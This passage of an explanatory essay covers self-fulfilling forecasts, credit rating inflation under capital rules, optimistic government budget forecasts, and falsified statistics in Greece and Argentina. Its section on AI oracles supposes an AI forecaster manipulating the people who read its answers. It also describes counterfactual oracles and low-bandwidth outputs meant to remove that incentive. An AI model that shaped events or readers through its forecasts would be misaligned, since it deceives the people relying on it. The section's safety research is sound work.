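Changing the scoring rule can solve only part of this, since an honest forecaster could still settle on 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule will sometimes give an inaccurate forecast a better score than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations with squared error, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, if there is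 a limit to how strongly the event responds to the forecast, they can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point by making the penalty for inaccuracy grow quickly compared with the reward for making the event more or less likely. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs scoring rules that use the possibility of an audit, such as a court order for a financial institution's documents, to deter manipulation. Audits seem better suited to catching a forecaster who misreported its beliefs than one who honestly reported the worse of two forecasts that would each have come true if published.

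### Learning from a record that the forecasts created

A forecaster doesn't need to plan any of this. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when someone repeatedly retrains a predictive model on the outcomes that followed its earlier predictions. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own predictions produce, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They found that retraining leads to such a model when, roughly, outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions.

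In the bank example, a forecaster that keeps replacing its forecast with the chance of a run that the previous forecast produced will drift down to 10% if it starts at 59%, and up to 90% if it starts at 61%. Someone who wanted banks to fail would need to distort only the early forecasts, by 2 points. After that, the forecaster's own record would support the higher number.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a much more general result, which covers "no-regret" algorithms, a common class of learning methods that in the long run do about as well as the best single model in hindsight. However people respond to predictions, these algorithms settle into a stable pattern, which may involve choosing at random among several models. This rules out a runaway spiral, but the stable pattern isn't necessarily a good one. *Revisiting the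 Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can shape events while its predictions remain "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes, meaning that no practical test of the record would reveal a flaw. We therefore can't tell from a good track record whether a forecaster foresaw bank runs or helped to cause them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the reward for influencing people. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism, a random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The system is scored only on the erased answers, which can't have affected anything, and people read the others. Because the system can't predict which answers will be erased, its best strategy is always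 to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 20% without a published forecast. The oracle answers 20% and has no incentive to start a panic. On Oesterheld and colleagues' curve, publishing that number would reduce the chance to about 16%, so the forecast would be too high as soon as people read it. That is acceptable for a warning, which is meant to prevent the event, but less helpful to someone who needs to know what will happen after everyone has reacted.

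As with randomised decisions, the method works only if people sometimes give up the benefit of the forecast. If the device erases 1% of answers, it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored ones. A finance minister in a real banking crisis would also be tempted to recover an erased answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases answers only in the system's model of the world. People then receive every answer, but the quality of each one depends on how well the system can model a world without it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can transmit only a small amount of information, which limits its ability to manipulate its readers.

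### Good forecasts that nobody trusts

All these problems give decision-makers reason to be suspicious, and suspicion does harm of its own. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, measured this harm in a laboratory experiment with students. Eight traders bet on which of three situations was the real one. Half of them could rule out one of the two false situations and the other half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to find the truth. Four managers watched the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost 400, and keeping the status quo earned a certain 100. With these payoffs, a manager should vote for a policy only if it has at least a 62.5% chance of being right.

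In some rounds, two traders would gain 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round included these manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did.

When everyone knew there were no manipulators, 89.3% of managers' votes followed the highest price. That share fell to 75.6% when there were no manipulators but people suspected there might be. The prices were just as good in those markets, with the right answer priced highest in 95.2% of them, compared with 92.9% when nobody had reason for suspicion. The suspicious managers would have earned 374 points on average by always following the highest price, but their votes were worth only 237, which is 37% less.

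That comparison is a little unfair to the managers, who couldn't know they were in a safe round. But following the highest price would still have earned an average of 242 points across all the rounds in those sessions, with and without manipulators, far more than the safe 100.

Managers did worse still when manipulators were present. The right answer had the highest price in about 75% of markets when everyone knew about the manipulators, and in 68% when they didn't. Following the price would still have beaten the status quo on average. But many managers voted for a policy with a lower price, including 30.4% of those who knew that manipulators were active. As a result, their votes were worth less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market. The highest price was more reliable when it was at least four times the next highest, in which case it belonged to the right answer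 in 25 out of 28 markets with manipulators.

These managers were students who saw only the prices of trades completed during two minutes of trading. More experienced professionals might be better at recognising distorted prices. But if suspicion has a similar effect elsewhere, someone who wants to prevent a decision may not need to change the forecast. A company facing a new regulation could benefit just from a rumour that somebody had rigged the forecast to favour the regulation.

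## Did credit ratings get worse once rules relied on them?

Unlike the student managers in Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's experiment, who could ignore a price they distrusted, banks and insurers often can't ignore a credit rating, because regulators have written ratings into the rules these firms must follow. This practice, called *regulatory reliance*, gives a rating legal and financial effects whether or not anyone believes it.

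The evidence suggests that ratings became more generous as rules came to rely on them. It is harder to say how much the rules contributed, because the agencies began charging the borrowers they rated in the same years, and the most important set of rules also kept new agencies out.

### What a notch is worth to an insurer

An insurer's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its obligations, and it absorbs losses before policyholders lose anything. Regulators require more capital when an insurer buys riskier investments. In the United States, each state supervises its own insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the rules. A life insurer must hold capital equal to a percentage of each bond's value, and the bond's rating determines the percentage.

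*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) gives the capital charge as 3.151% for a bond rated BB+ and 6.017% for one rated BB−. On a $100 million bond, that two-notch difference changes the required capital by about $2.9 million. If each dollar of capital costs the insurer 5 cents a year more than its other funding, the better rating saves it about $143,000 a year, whether or not the rating is accurate.

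*Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) traces rules that rely on ratings to 1931, when US regulators made banks value their lower-rated bonds at market prices. In 1936 regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. The largest expansion came in June 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told brokers calculating their capital to reduce each bond's value by a percentage based on its rating. If any agency's ratings had counted, a broker could have set up a friendly agency of its own, so the SEC accepted only "nationally recognized" agencies, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the same list.

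*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, shows that SEC officials privately questioned how reliable the ratings were and argued about endorsing agencies that took fees from borrowers. Some wanted to use market prices instead of ratings.

Joining the SEC's list of recognized rating agencies made an agency's ratings more valuable. The SEC added a Canadian agency, DBRS, in 2003, and Kisgen and Strahan found in 2010 that its ratings then had a significantly larger effect on borrowers' interest costs, although DBRS presumably knew no more about those borrowers than before.

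### When selling the label pays better than checking

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that an agency with this kind of "regulatory license" could stay in business without producing useful information. Opp, Opp and Harris worked out under what conditions that would happen in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013).

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main idea. Suppose 100 companies each want to sell a bond for $100 million. Half are sound companies whose bonds are worth $102 million each to investors, and the rest are weak companies whose bonds are worth $97 million each. Nobody can tell them apart without a rating agency, and the average bond is worth only $99.5 million, so investors won't buy any of them unrated. Examining each company costs the agency $0.5 million, and it charges the most a company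 will pay for the top rating.

With no regulation, the agency examines all 100 companies, charges each sound one $2 million, and makes $50 million after paying for the examinations. If it gave every company the top rating without examining any of them, investors would know the rating meant nothing and refuse to buy.

If a rule lets investors hold less capital against a top-rated bond, they will pay more for it, so the rating agency can raise its fee by the same amount.

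| Value of the capital saving, per bond | Agency's profit if it examines companies | Agency's profit if it gives everyone the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $2 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| $3 million | $200 million | $250 million |

Once the saving exceeds $2 million, the agency does better by not examining the bonds. If the rule saves investors $3 million, they will pay up to $102.5 million for each bond, even though they know it is worth only $99.5 million on average. The agency's reputation for accuracy no longer protects anyone, because its customers aren't paying for accuracy. This puts the people the capital rule was supposed to protect at risk.

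In the full model, the agency also decides how carefully to check what it rates. A modest regulatory benefit can make ratings more or less informative, but it always increases the number of top ratings. The model has a single agency, and it doesn't show whether real capital savings have ever been large enough to make an agency stop checking altogether.

### Moody's before and after 1975

Behr and colleagues compared corporate bonds that Moody's had rated by May 1975 with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978. By the end of 1987, about 2.2% of the earlier group had defaulted, against about 6.5% of the later one. The gap narrowed somewhat when they compared bonds with the same rating, but it remained highly significant.

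*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* also examines companies rated Baa, Moody's lowest investment grade and its equivalent of BBB. In the published version, companies that Moody's first rated Baa after the rules came in were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade later. The 2014 version gets a similar figure from a linear regression, where it means about 19 more downgrades for every 100 companies. For all investment-grade companies, the difference was 8 per 100. Many rules used the line just below Baa as their cutoff, so we would expect regulatory reliance to do the most damage there. The default figures, however, show no special effect at Baa.

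Moody's seems to have inflated its ratings, but it still ranked companies in the right order. After 1975, a Baa company was 3.6 times as likely to default as one rated A, the next grade up. Defaults increased more among small companies, whose failure would have embarrassed Moody's less, which suggests that it still cared about its reputation.

Behr and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They found no significant change in quality when they repeated the test with earlier or later dates for the rules. Leaving out ratings from the 1974–75 recession made little difference. But the gap in defaults fell to 2.8 percentage points when they limited the earlier group to ratings that Moody's had issued or changed in the 42 months before the rules. This is probably the fairer comparison, because the full earlier group includes bonds that had already survived for many years.

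The 1975 rules made ratings more valuable and also protected three agencies from competition, so the two effects are hard to separate. Only four more agencies joined the list of recognized agencies over the next 25 years, and all four disappeared through mergers. Moody's may have relaxed its standards because customers needed its ratings for regulatory purposes, or because they had few other agencies to turn to. All three big agencies joined the list together, so there was no similar agency outside it to compare them with.

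More competition would not necessarily have helped. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch won more business from them. A strict agency can lose customers to its rivals.

### Does it matter who pays?

Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Photocopiers may have forced the change by making it easy for investors to share the manuals that the agencies sold. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings during and after the four-year gap. While only Moody's was charging borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to Moody's level.

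Comparing the two agencies removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a recession. Both joined the SEC's list in 1975, so the new rules probably don't explain why S&P caught up. But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, and S&P might have been too strict before. Later studies cited by Behr and colleagues give better evidence on accuracy. They found that ratings paid for by investors predicted trouble better than those paid for by borrowers.

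The decline at Moody's seems to have begun with the SEC's rules rather than with S&P's switch. Behr and colleagues found that the bonds Moody's rated between July 1974 and May 1975, after the switch but before the rules, were no more likely to default than earlier ones. This evidence is limited because it covers only eleven months of ratings.

The SEC later added Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, to its list of recognized agencies. Bruno and colleagues found in 2013 that its ratings did not get worse afterward. So ratings don't always get worse when rules rely on them, at least when the people paying for the ratings want them to be accurate.

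### Mortgage securities and the reforms of 2010

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into pools and sold slices of each pool. The safest slices were paid first, and a rating agency decided how much of the pool could carry its top rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 such pools, known as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and compared the size of each AAA slice with the size that a leading agency's own model would have allowed.

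The agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its model allowed. Its adjustments tended to be biggest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA slices, and the CDOs with the biggest adjustments were later downgraded the most. If analysts had been correcting for something the model left out, their adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate. This is strong evidence of inflation, but it doesn't show whether fees or rules were responsible. The banks creating CDOs paid for the ratings, and many buyers needed less capital if they held AAA debt, so fees and rules both encouraged inflated ratings.

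*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts how S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. The agencies have argued that the complexity of these products caused the errors and that their ratings of simpler debt were sound. But Moody's ratings of ordinary corporate debt got worse after 1975, which is evidence against the second claim.

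Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an office at the SEC to supervise the rating agencies. The Act also ordered studies of how agencies are paid, but borrowers still usually pay for their own ratings. State insurance regulators remained free to rely on ratings, and they still do, according to *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, a briefing by NAIC staff (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026).

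If anything, insurance regulators had come to rely on ratings more. From January 2004, insurers no longer had to submit investment-grade bonds to the NAIC's own analysts if a recognised agency had rated them. Insurance Journal (2003) reported plans to extend the exemption. The NAIC now converts most ratings into capital charges automatically.

### Investors who wanted a higher rating

A *private letter rating* is one that the agency shows only to the party paying for it and a few others. The NAIC accepts it, as it does a public rating, when calculating how much capital insurers must hold. US life insurers' holdings of bonds with such ratings grew roughly tenfold in under a decade, reaching $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of the assets in their main investment accounts. Insurers say they use private letters to keep sensitive information confidential, while critics say the purpose is to get lenient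 ratings.

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested these explanations using a reform of the capital charges. The NAIC used to sort bonds into six categories, so BB+ and BB− bonds both carried a charge of 4.46%. Since the end of 2021 it has used 20 categories. The charge on BB+ bonds fell and the charge on BB− bonds rose, so insurers that had bought the riskiest bonds in each old category lost the most. Insurers had known the new charges since 2017, which gave them time to prepare. If confidentiality were the only reason to use private letters, the size of an insurer's loss from the reform should not have affected its use of them.

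Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, privately rated bonds made up about 9 percentage points more of an insurer's assets in 2022 for each percentage point that the reform added to its charges. But the increase in charges was only about 0.2 points larger for the most affected tenth of these insurers than for the least affected tenth, so the difference in their holdings of these bonds was a little under 2% of assets. The reform explains some of the growth in private ratings, but probably not most of it. Smaller insurers showed no clear response.

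By 2025 the effect had disappeared among large insurers too. Drexler and Polacek attribute this partly to a rule that, since 2022, has required insurers to give the NAIC the reasoning behind each private rating. The effect may also have disappeared because insurers less affected by the reform caught up.

To find out whether the ratings were inflated, Drexler and Polacek then compared defaults on bonds that insurers had bought between 2020 and 2024.

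| Type of bond | Defaults, private rating | Yearly default rate, private rating | Defaults, public rating | Yearly default rate, public rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 34 | 0.43% | 53 | 0.09% |
| Speculative grade | 30 | 0.80% | 119 | 0.87% |

After adjusting for the bonds' ratings and other features, they found that privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, a difference that is statistically significant only at the 10% level. This is about as large as the difference between bonds rated one notch apart. In S&P's records, 0.51% of BBB borrowers default within three years, compared with 1.17% of those rated BBB−.

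For safer bonds the difference was 1.3 points, which the paper equates to three notches. There was no difference among the riskier bonds. The safer group includes only bonds rated BBB+ or higher, so it leaves out the two lowest investment grades, although the paper describes the result as applying to investment-grade bonds. These estimates depend on a few dozen defaults, and a recession could change them a lot.

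### Why a high yield doesn't prove that a rating is inflated

Many analysts look for inflated ratings by comparing bond yields. Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than similar publicly rated bonds with the same rating. That is about the difference in yield between publicly rated A− and BBB− bonds, which would suggest that all private ratings were inflated by three notches.

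But investors also demand a higher yield on a bond that is hard to sell. An insurer that suddenly needs cash may have to sell the bond at a low price, even if the borrower is certain to repay. A rating covers only the chance of default, so an agency that ignores this risk hasn't inflated the rating.

Drexler and Polacek therefore measured how much the price fell when an insurer sold a large part of a bond issue. Selling the industry's entire holding raised the yield by about 0.47 points more if the bond had a private rating, although part of that estimate is statistically weak. One notch of extra default risk adds about 0.57 points. Together these explain most of the difference in yields, with default risk accounting for less than half of the difference. The two effects can't be separated completely, because a secret rating that buyers distrust may itself make a bond harder to sell.

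Investors seem to have understood the risk, as they do in Opp, Opp and Harris's model. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield instead of the same rating, the difference in default rates almost vanished. The capital rule, however, treated the rating as accurate.

The ratings here still seem to have been inflated even though investors paid for them, which is the usual remedy for inflated ratings. An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating, but an insurer that has already decided to buy it wants a high one. Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki (2019), in *Assessing the Quality of Bank Loan Ratings*, found a similar problem in banking, where a better rating on a loan lowers the capital the lender needs. Ratings were too high for borrowers outsiders knew little about, where an agency can most easily give a lender the rating it wants. So who pays for a rating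 matters mainly because of what they want it for, and rules that rely on ratings can change that.

### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

Li, Oh and Ricciardi, of Columbia Business School, reached a similar conclusion in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026). Institutional Investor reports that they found insurers were twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond as a publicly rated one with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often. When a bond moved from the NAIC's own analysts to a private rating, its grade went up more than four times as often as it went down. The researchers estimated that insurers would need $4.5 billion more capital if the charges on privately rated bonds matched their risk. The Royal Gazette notes that the losses were still below 1%, but that these were fairly good years for borrowers.

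KBRA, a rating agency, published a rebuttal by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). KBRA has a stake in the question because it is one of the main providers of private ratings, according to Private Equity Wire, and it discloses that issuers and insurers pay it. Some of its objections are still good. A write-down is an accounting decision that may precede a default or never lead to one, and the Columbia study counts a tiny write-down the same as a huge one. The capital estimate assumes that every private rating is two notches too high, although the strongest evidence comes from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about a tenth of the total. KBRA also points out that about $4 billion is roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital.

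In a paper published three months later, Drexler and Polacek answer part of the first objection by counting defaults instead of write-downs. They count a bond as defaulted when an insurer reports it in the NAIC's lowest category. If private agencies are slow to downgrade, this method will miss some of the defaults those agencies should have recognised, so the true gap could be larger.

The two studies differ on which bonds show the problem. According to KBRA, the Columbia evidence is strongest for speculative-grade bonds, while Drexler and Polacek find no gap among riskier bonds and a large gap among safer ones. Both find that privately rated bonds do worse overall, but neither reliably shows which ratings are wrong. The industry average may also hide trouble at particular companies. Li and colleagues found that private ratings were most common at the largest insurers with the most high-yield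 debt.

KBRA (2026) also says that it uses the same methods for private and public ratings. Even if every agency does so honestly, insurers can still get inflated ratings by shopping around. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely, independently, to rate a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low. An insurer that asks all three and uses the highest rating gets one that is two-thirds of a notch too high on average. If the ratings are private, nobody else has to see the two it rejected.

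There are also more agencies to choose from than before. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that smaller, specialised agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from about 2,000 four years earlier, while the big three stayed at roughly 1,000. One of the main providers is Egan-Jones, whose ratings had held up when it first joined the SEC's list. Ratings inflation after 1975 occurred when three agencies were protected from competition, but this time it occurred as new agencies competed for business. Rules relied on ratings in both periods, so it is hard to blame the earlier decline on restricted entry alone.

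### Can insurance regulators reject a rating?

They can now, but published accounts disagree about when the power took effect. An NAIC committee approved it in August 2024, and Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* gives the planned start as 1 January 2026. Drexler and Polacek treat that as the actual start, but KBRA said in June 2026 that the start had been delayed. The NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) confirm the delay. The NAIC formally adopted the power on 19 November 2024 but had to build the software for it, and the basic functions were working by the August 2026 meeting. Drexler and Polacek suggest the power might have reduced the use of private letters by 2025, but that could only have happened if insurers were reacting in advance.

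According to Sonnichsen and colleagues, NAIC analysts who doubt a bond's rating ask the insurers holding the bond for information, which can take up to 90 days, and then produce their own rating. If the two differ by at least three notches, a group of state regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to stop using the agency's rating. The NAIC expects this to happen only in "the most egregious circumstances".

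That may catch an absurd rating, but it can't correct a small, widespread bias. Suppose an insurer holds $1 billion of bonds rated BB+ that all deserve BB−. It is about $29 million short of the required capital, and regulators can't overrule any of the ratings.

The NAIC would also struggle without the agencies. After an intruder got into its computer systems in June 2026, some agencies stopped sending their ratings, and the NAIC had to suspend the automatic conversion of ratings into capital grades for weeks. In 2023, the NAIC had decided to use its own model to assess collateralized loan obligations (pools of company loans). Actuaries later recommended keeping the agencies' ratings and adjusting the capital charges, and in August 2026 NAIC staff proposed dropping the plan.

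A separate proposal, still in draft, would have the NAIC vet the agencies themselves. At present, any agency on the SEC's list can apply to have its ratings count, and staff admit in their briefing that regulators rely on these agencies "with no oversight". *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports about 90 pages of comments on the proposal, including a warning from S&P that comparing agencies would encourage them to copy one another. Fitch wants regulators to judge each agency by how often the borrowers it rated went on to default. Agencies would find that test hard to dispute, but it would be slow. Among the privately rated investment-grade bonds that life insurers bought over five years, there were only 34 defaults across all agencies, too few to show which agencies were too generous.

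## When do governments bend the figures that bind them?

A government that has to keep its deficit below a limit relies on its own finance ministry to forecast the deficit and its own statistics office to measure it. That puts it in an easier position than an insurer that wants a generous rating, which has to find an agency willing to give one. Governments have falsified statistics in a few well-documented cases. Overly optimistic forecasts are much more common, but it is harder to tell which are dishonest.

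### Forecasting a way under the 3% limit

Countries that use the euro must keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. The Stability and Growth Pact, the agreement behind this limit, also requires each government to send the European Commission its budget forecasts for at least three years ahead. A government that forecasts a deficit above the limit risks a reprimand, so it has a reason to forecast a smaller one and blame the economy if the actual deficit turns out larger.

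A finance minister can bring the forecast deficit under the limit without cutting spending. Suppose GDP is €1,000 billion, spending is €430 billion and revenue is €390 billion, so the deficit is 4% of GDP. The minister assumes that for three years the economy will grow one percentage point a year faster than the evidence supports. Forecast GDP is then 3% higher and tax revenue rises in proportion, while spending stays the same. The forecast deficit falls to about 2.7% of GDP.

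*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 17 European countries, mostly between 1999 and 2011. On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.5% of GDP one year ahead, 1.3% two years ahead and 2.4% three years ahead. These errors alone are not evidence of manipulation, because few people foresaw the financial crisis of 2008, and governments inside and outside the euro tended to assume that booms would last.

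Euro members, which faced sanctions or at least embarrassment for running deficits above 3% of GDP, usually made forecasts about as optimistic as those of other European countries. But among countries whose latest deficit was above that limit, euro members' one-year forecasts were too optimistic by an extra 1.8% of GDP. For two-year forecasts the extra bias was 2.2%, though that estimate is less certain. Before the crisis, actual deficits often exceeded the limit, but a euro member forecast only once that it would still be over the limit in two years' time.

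It is less clear that the 3% line itself caused this. Euro members' forecasts were more optimistic when their deficits were larger, and after Frankel and Schreger accounted for that, they could no longer detect a separate jump in optimism at the line. Budget forecasts also depend partly on what governments say they will do, so an over-optimistic forecast can come from a minister who sincerely planned spending cuts but lost the vote in parliament, or from one who never meant to cut.

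Still, the direction of the bias seems to depend on which outcome a government most wants to avoid. Frankel and Schreger cite research on Canada, which underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then overestimated them for a decade, perhaps because it had promised a balanced budget and didn't want to miss the target.

### Do fiscal councils make forecasts more honest?

A fiscal council is a public body, independent of the finance ministry, that produces budget forecasts or checks the ministry's. Frankel and Schreger found that governments of euro members over the 3% deficit limit made less optimistic forecasts if they had a council making its own budget forecasts, by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. No EU country was legally obliged to use its council's numbers, so any effect must have come from persuasion or fear of embarrassment.

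Those estimates are probably too large because, as Frankel and Schreger point out, a country that cares about honest forecasts is more likely to set up a council. After the euro crisis, EU rules gave councils a formal role everywhere, including in countries that might not have set one up voluntarily, and by 2025 the European Commission counted 31 of them. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts from before and after a country set up its council.

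Studies conflict on whether fiscal councils improve government forecasts. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) used differences in when councils were set up across 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of a council's creation, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts shrank after four or five. But *Fiscal Forecast Errors in the Eurozone* (Lorenti, Mora-Ruano and colleagues, 2025), which covered eleven euro members from 1999 to 2020, found that councils had not made budget projections more prudent.

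Both could be right, because forecasts can become more accurate without becoming less biased. A ministry whose errors are +2 and −2 in alternate years has no bias. If a council helps it cut them to +1 and −1, its forecasts become twice as accurate but no more cautious. This doesn't reconcile all the findings, though. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2020) describes a study by two Commission economists, Jankovics and Sherwood, who found that councils had reduced optimism but not improved accuracy. It also cites Beetsma and colleagues, who found no meaningful effect on growth forecasts.

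Cronin and McQuinn's own data cover 2013 to 2018, when the new rules were in force, and in those years official growth forecasts were too pessimistic. The councils may not be the reason, because Europe was recovering from a deep slump, and forecasters who underestimate a recovery look cautious. Jankovics and Sherwood made the same point about their own result.

Outside forecasts can share the bias they are meant to reveal. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) found that the European Commission's forecasts had some of the same faults as the governments' own.

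Many governments do not produce overly optimistic forecasts. An analysis published by VoxEU found that the average error in EU budget forecasts was close to zero because the errors of persistently pessimistic governments offset those of persistently optimistic ones. The European Commission reports that an Austrian evaluation covering 2005 to 2023 found no systematic bias in the forecasts of either the finance ministry or the institute that supplies its economic outlook.

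### Greece, where the accurate figures led to a trial

Greece went beyond hopeful forecasts, and there is direct evidence that it reported false statistics. In October 2009 a newly elected government told the Commission that the 2008 deficit had been 7.7% of GDP instead of 5.0%, and that the 2009 deficit would be 12.5% instead of 3.7%. Recession explains part of the change for 2009, because 3.7% was a forecast made that spring, but it can't explain the change for 2008, a year that was already over. The Commission reported in January 2010 that Greek authorities had submitted incorrect data and broken accounting rules, and that political pressure had affected the figures. The statistics office was part of the finance ministry at the time.

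Greece then set up an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and put Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in charge. In November 2010 he raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit again, from 13.6% of GDP to 15.4%. Critics accused him of exaggerating it to justify the spending cuts that Greece's lenders were demanding. The EU's statistics office accepted his numbers. In 2017 a European Commission spokeswoman expressed "full confidence" in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards, Courthouse News reported.

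Prosecutors still charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit. The charge failed three times, most recently in 2019, but in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. According to the International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025), his offence was that he had not submitted the corrected deficit and debt figures to a vote. The European code of practice for official statistics makes the head of the office responsible for such decisions, so the figures are not subject to a vote. He also lost a case for "simple slander", which means making true statements that damage somebody's reputation (Amstat News, 2023).

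In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Andreas Georgiou a fair trial over the breach of duty. Two months later the Greek Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling against him. The opinion article *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) notes that the Greek courts ignored testimony from European officials and never asked the EU's court what the code meant. In September 2026 the Supreme Court annulled the remaining conviction, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

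No court found that Georgiou had falsified anything, and his figures stood throughout. Legal independence protected the figures much better than it protected him. Greece penalized him for honest reporting, when penalties are supposed to deter manipulation. The next statistician with an unwelcome number to publish will know what happened to him.

### Argentina's missing inflation

Early in 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics office. Official inflation soon fell well below the rates private economists and provincial governments were reporting.

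The government had a financial stake because it had issued a lot of debt that rose in value with the index. If prices rise by 20% a year, a 100-peso bond of this kind should be worth 207 pesos after four years. If official inflation is 8%, the government owes only 136 pesos.

The economist Alberto Cavallo independently checked Argentina's official consumer price index. For *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he wrote software that recorded prices daily from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, from October 2007 to March 2011. Prices at the Argentine supermarket rose more than 20% a year, compared with about 8% in the official index.

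Supermarket prices don't include rent or haircuts, so the two inflation rates could have differed without any manipulation. Results from the other four countries answer that objection, because the same method, with the same omissions, came close to the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Venezuela's government also had reason to want low inflation figures, yet Cavallo found no comparable gap there.

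The government kept manipulating the index after being caught. In 2011 it fined private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. In 2013 the IMF formally censured Argentina for failing to fix its data, the first time it had censured any member. INDEC rebuilt the index only after a new government took office in December 2015, almost nine years after Bevacqua's removal.

### Checking economic growth from space

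Few countries have an independent check on official figures like Cavallo's, and GDP is harder to check than consumer prices. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2021) compared reported GDP growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which gets brighter as economies grow and which a statistics office can't easily fake.

The method compares how much reported growth goes with a given increase in light. In simplified form,

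reported GDP growth = (*β* + *θ* × autocracy) × growth in night lights

where *autocracy* is a score for how unfree a country is. If governments reported honestly and lights followed the economy in the same way everywhere, *θ* would be zero. Martinez found that it was positive, and large enough to imply that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. An economy that really grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%. After 20 years, official GDP would be about 31% too high.

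The main objection is that a unit of light may correspond to a different amount of economic output in an autocracy, which might have more heavy industry or a newer electricity grid. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), reports that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistics offices do not account for the gap.

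The timing of the gap is better evidence, because it widens in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has most to gain from good news. There is no reason for the electricity grid to change on that schedule. The gap is also larger where constraints on the government are weaker. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez added that autocracies don't seem to inflate the parts of GDP that outsiders can verify, such as foreign trade. The excess is in government consumption and public investment, where the government is the only source of the data.

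This is strong evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't identify a falsified number in any particular country. Estimates for a single country can differ widely, as they do for China. *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) also used night lights and found that growth was rarely much below the official rate and in many years above it. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) used tax records and other indicators instead, and concluded that China had overstated its growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016.

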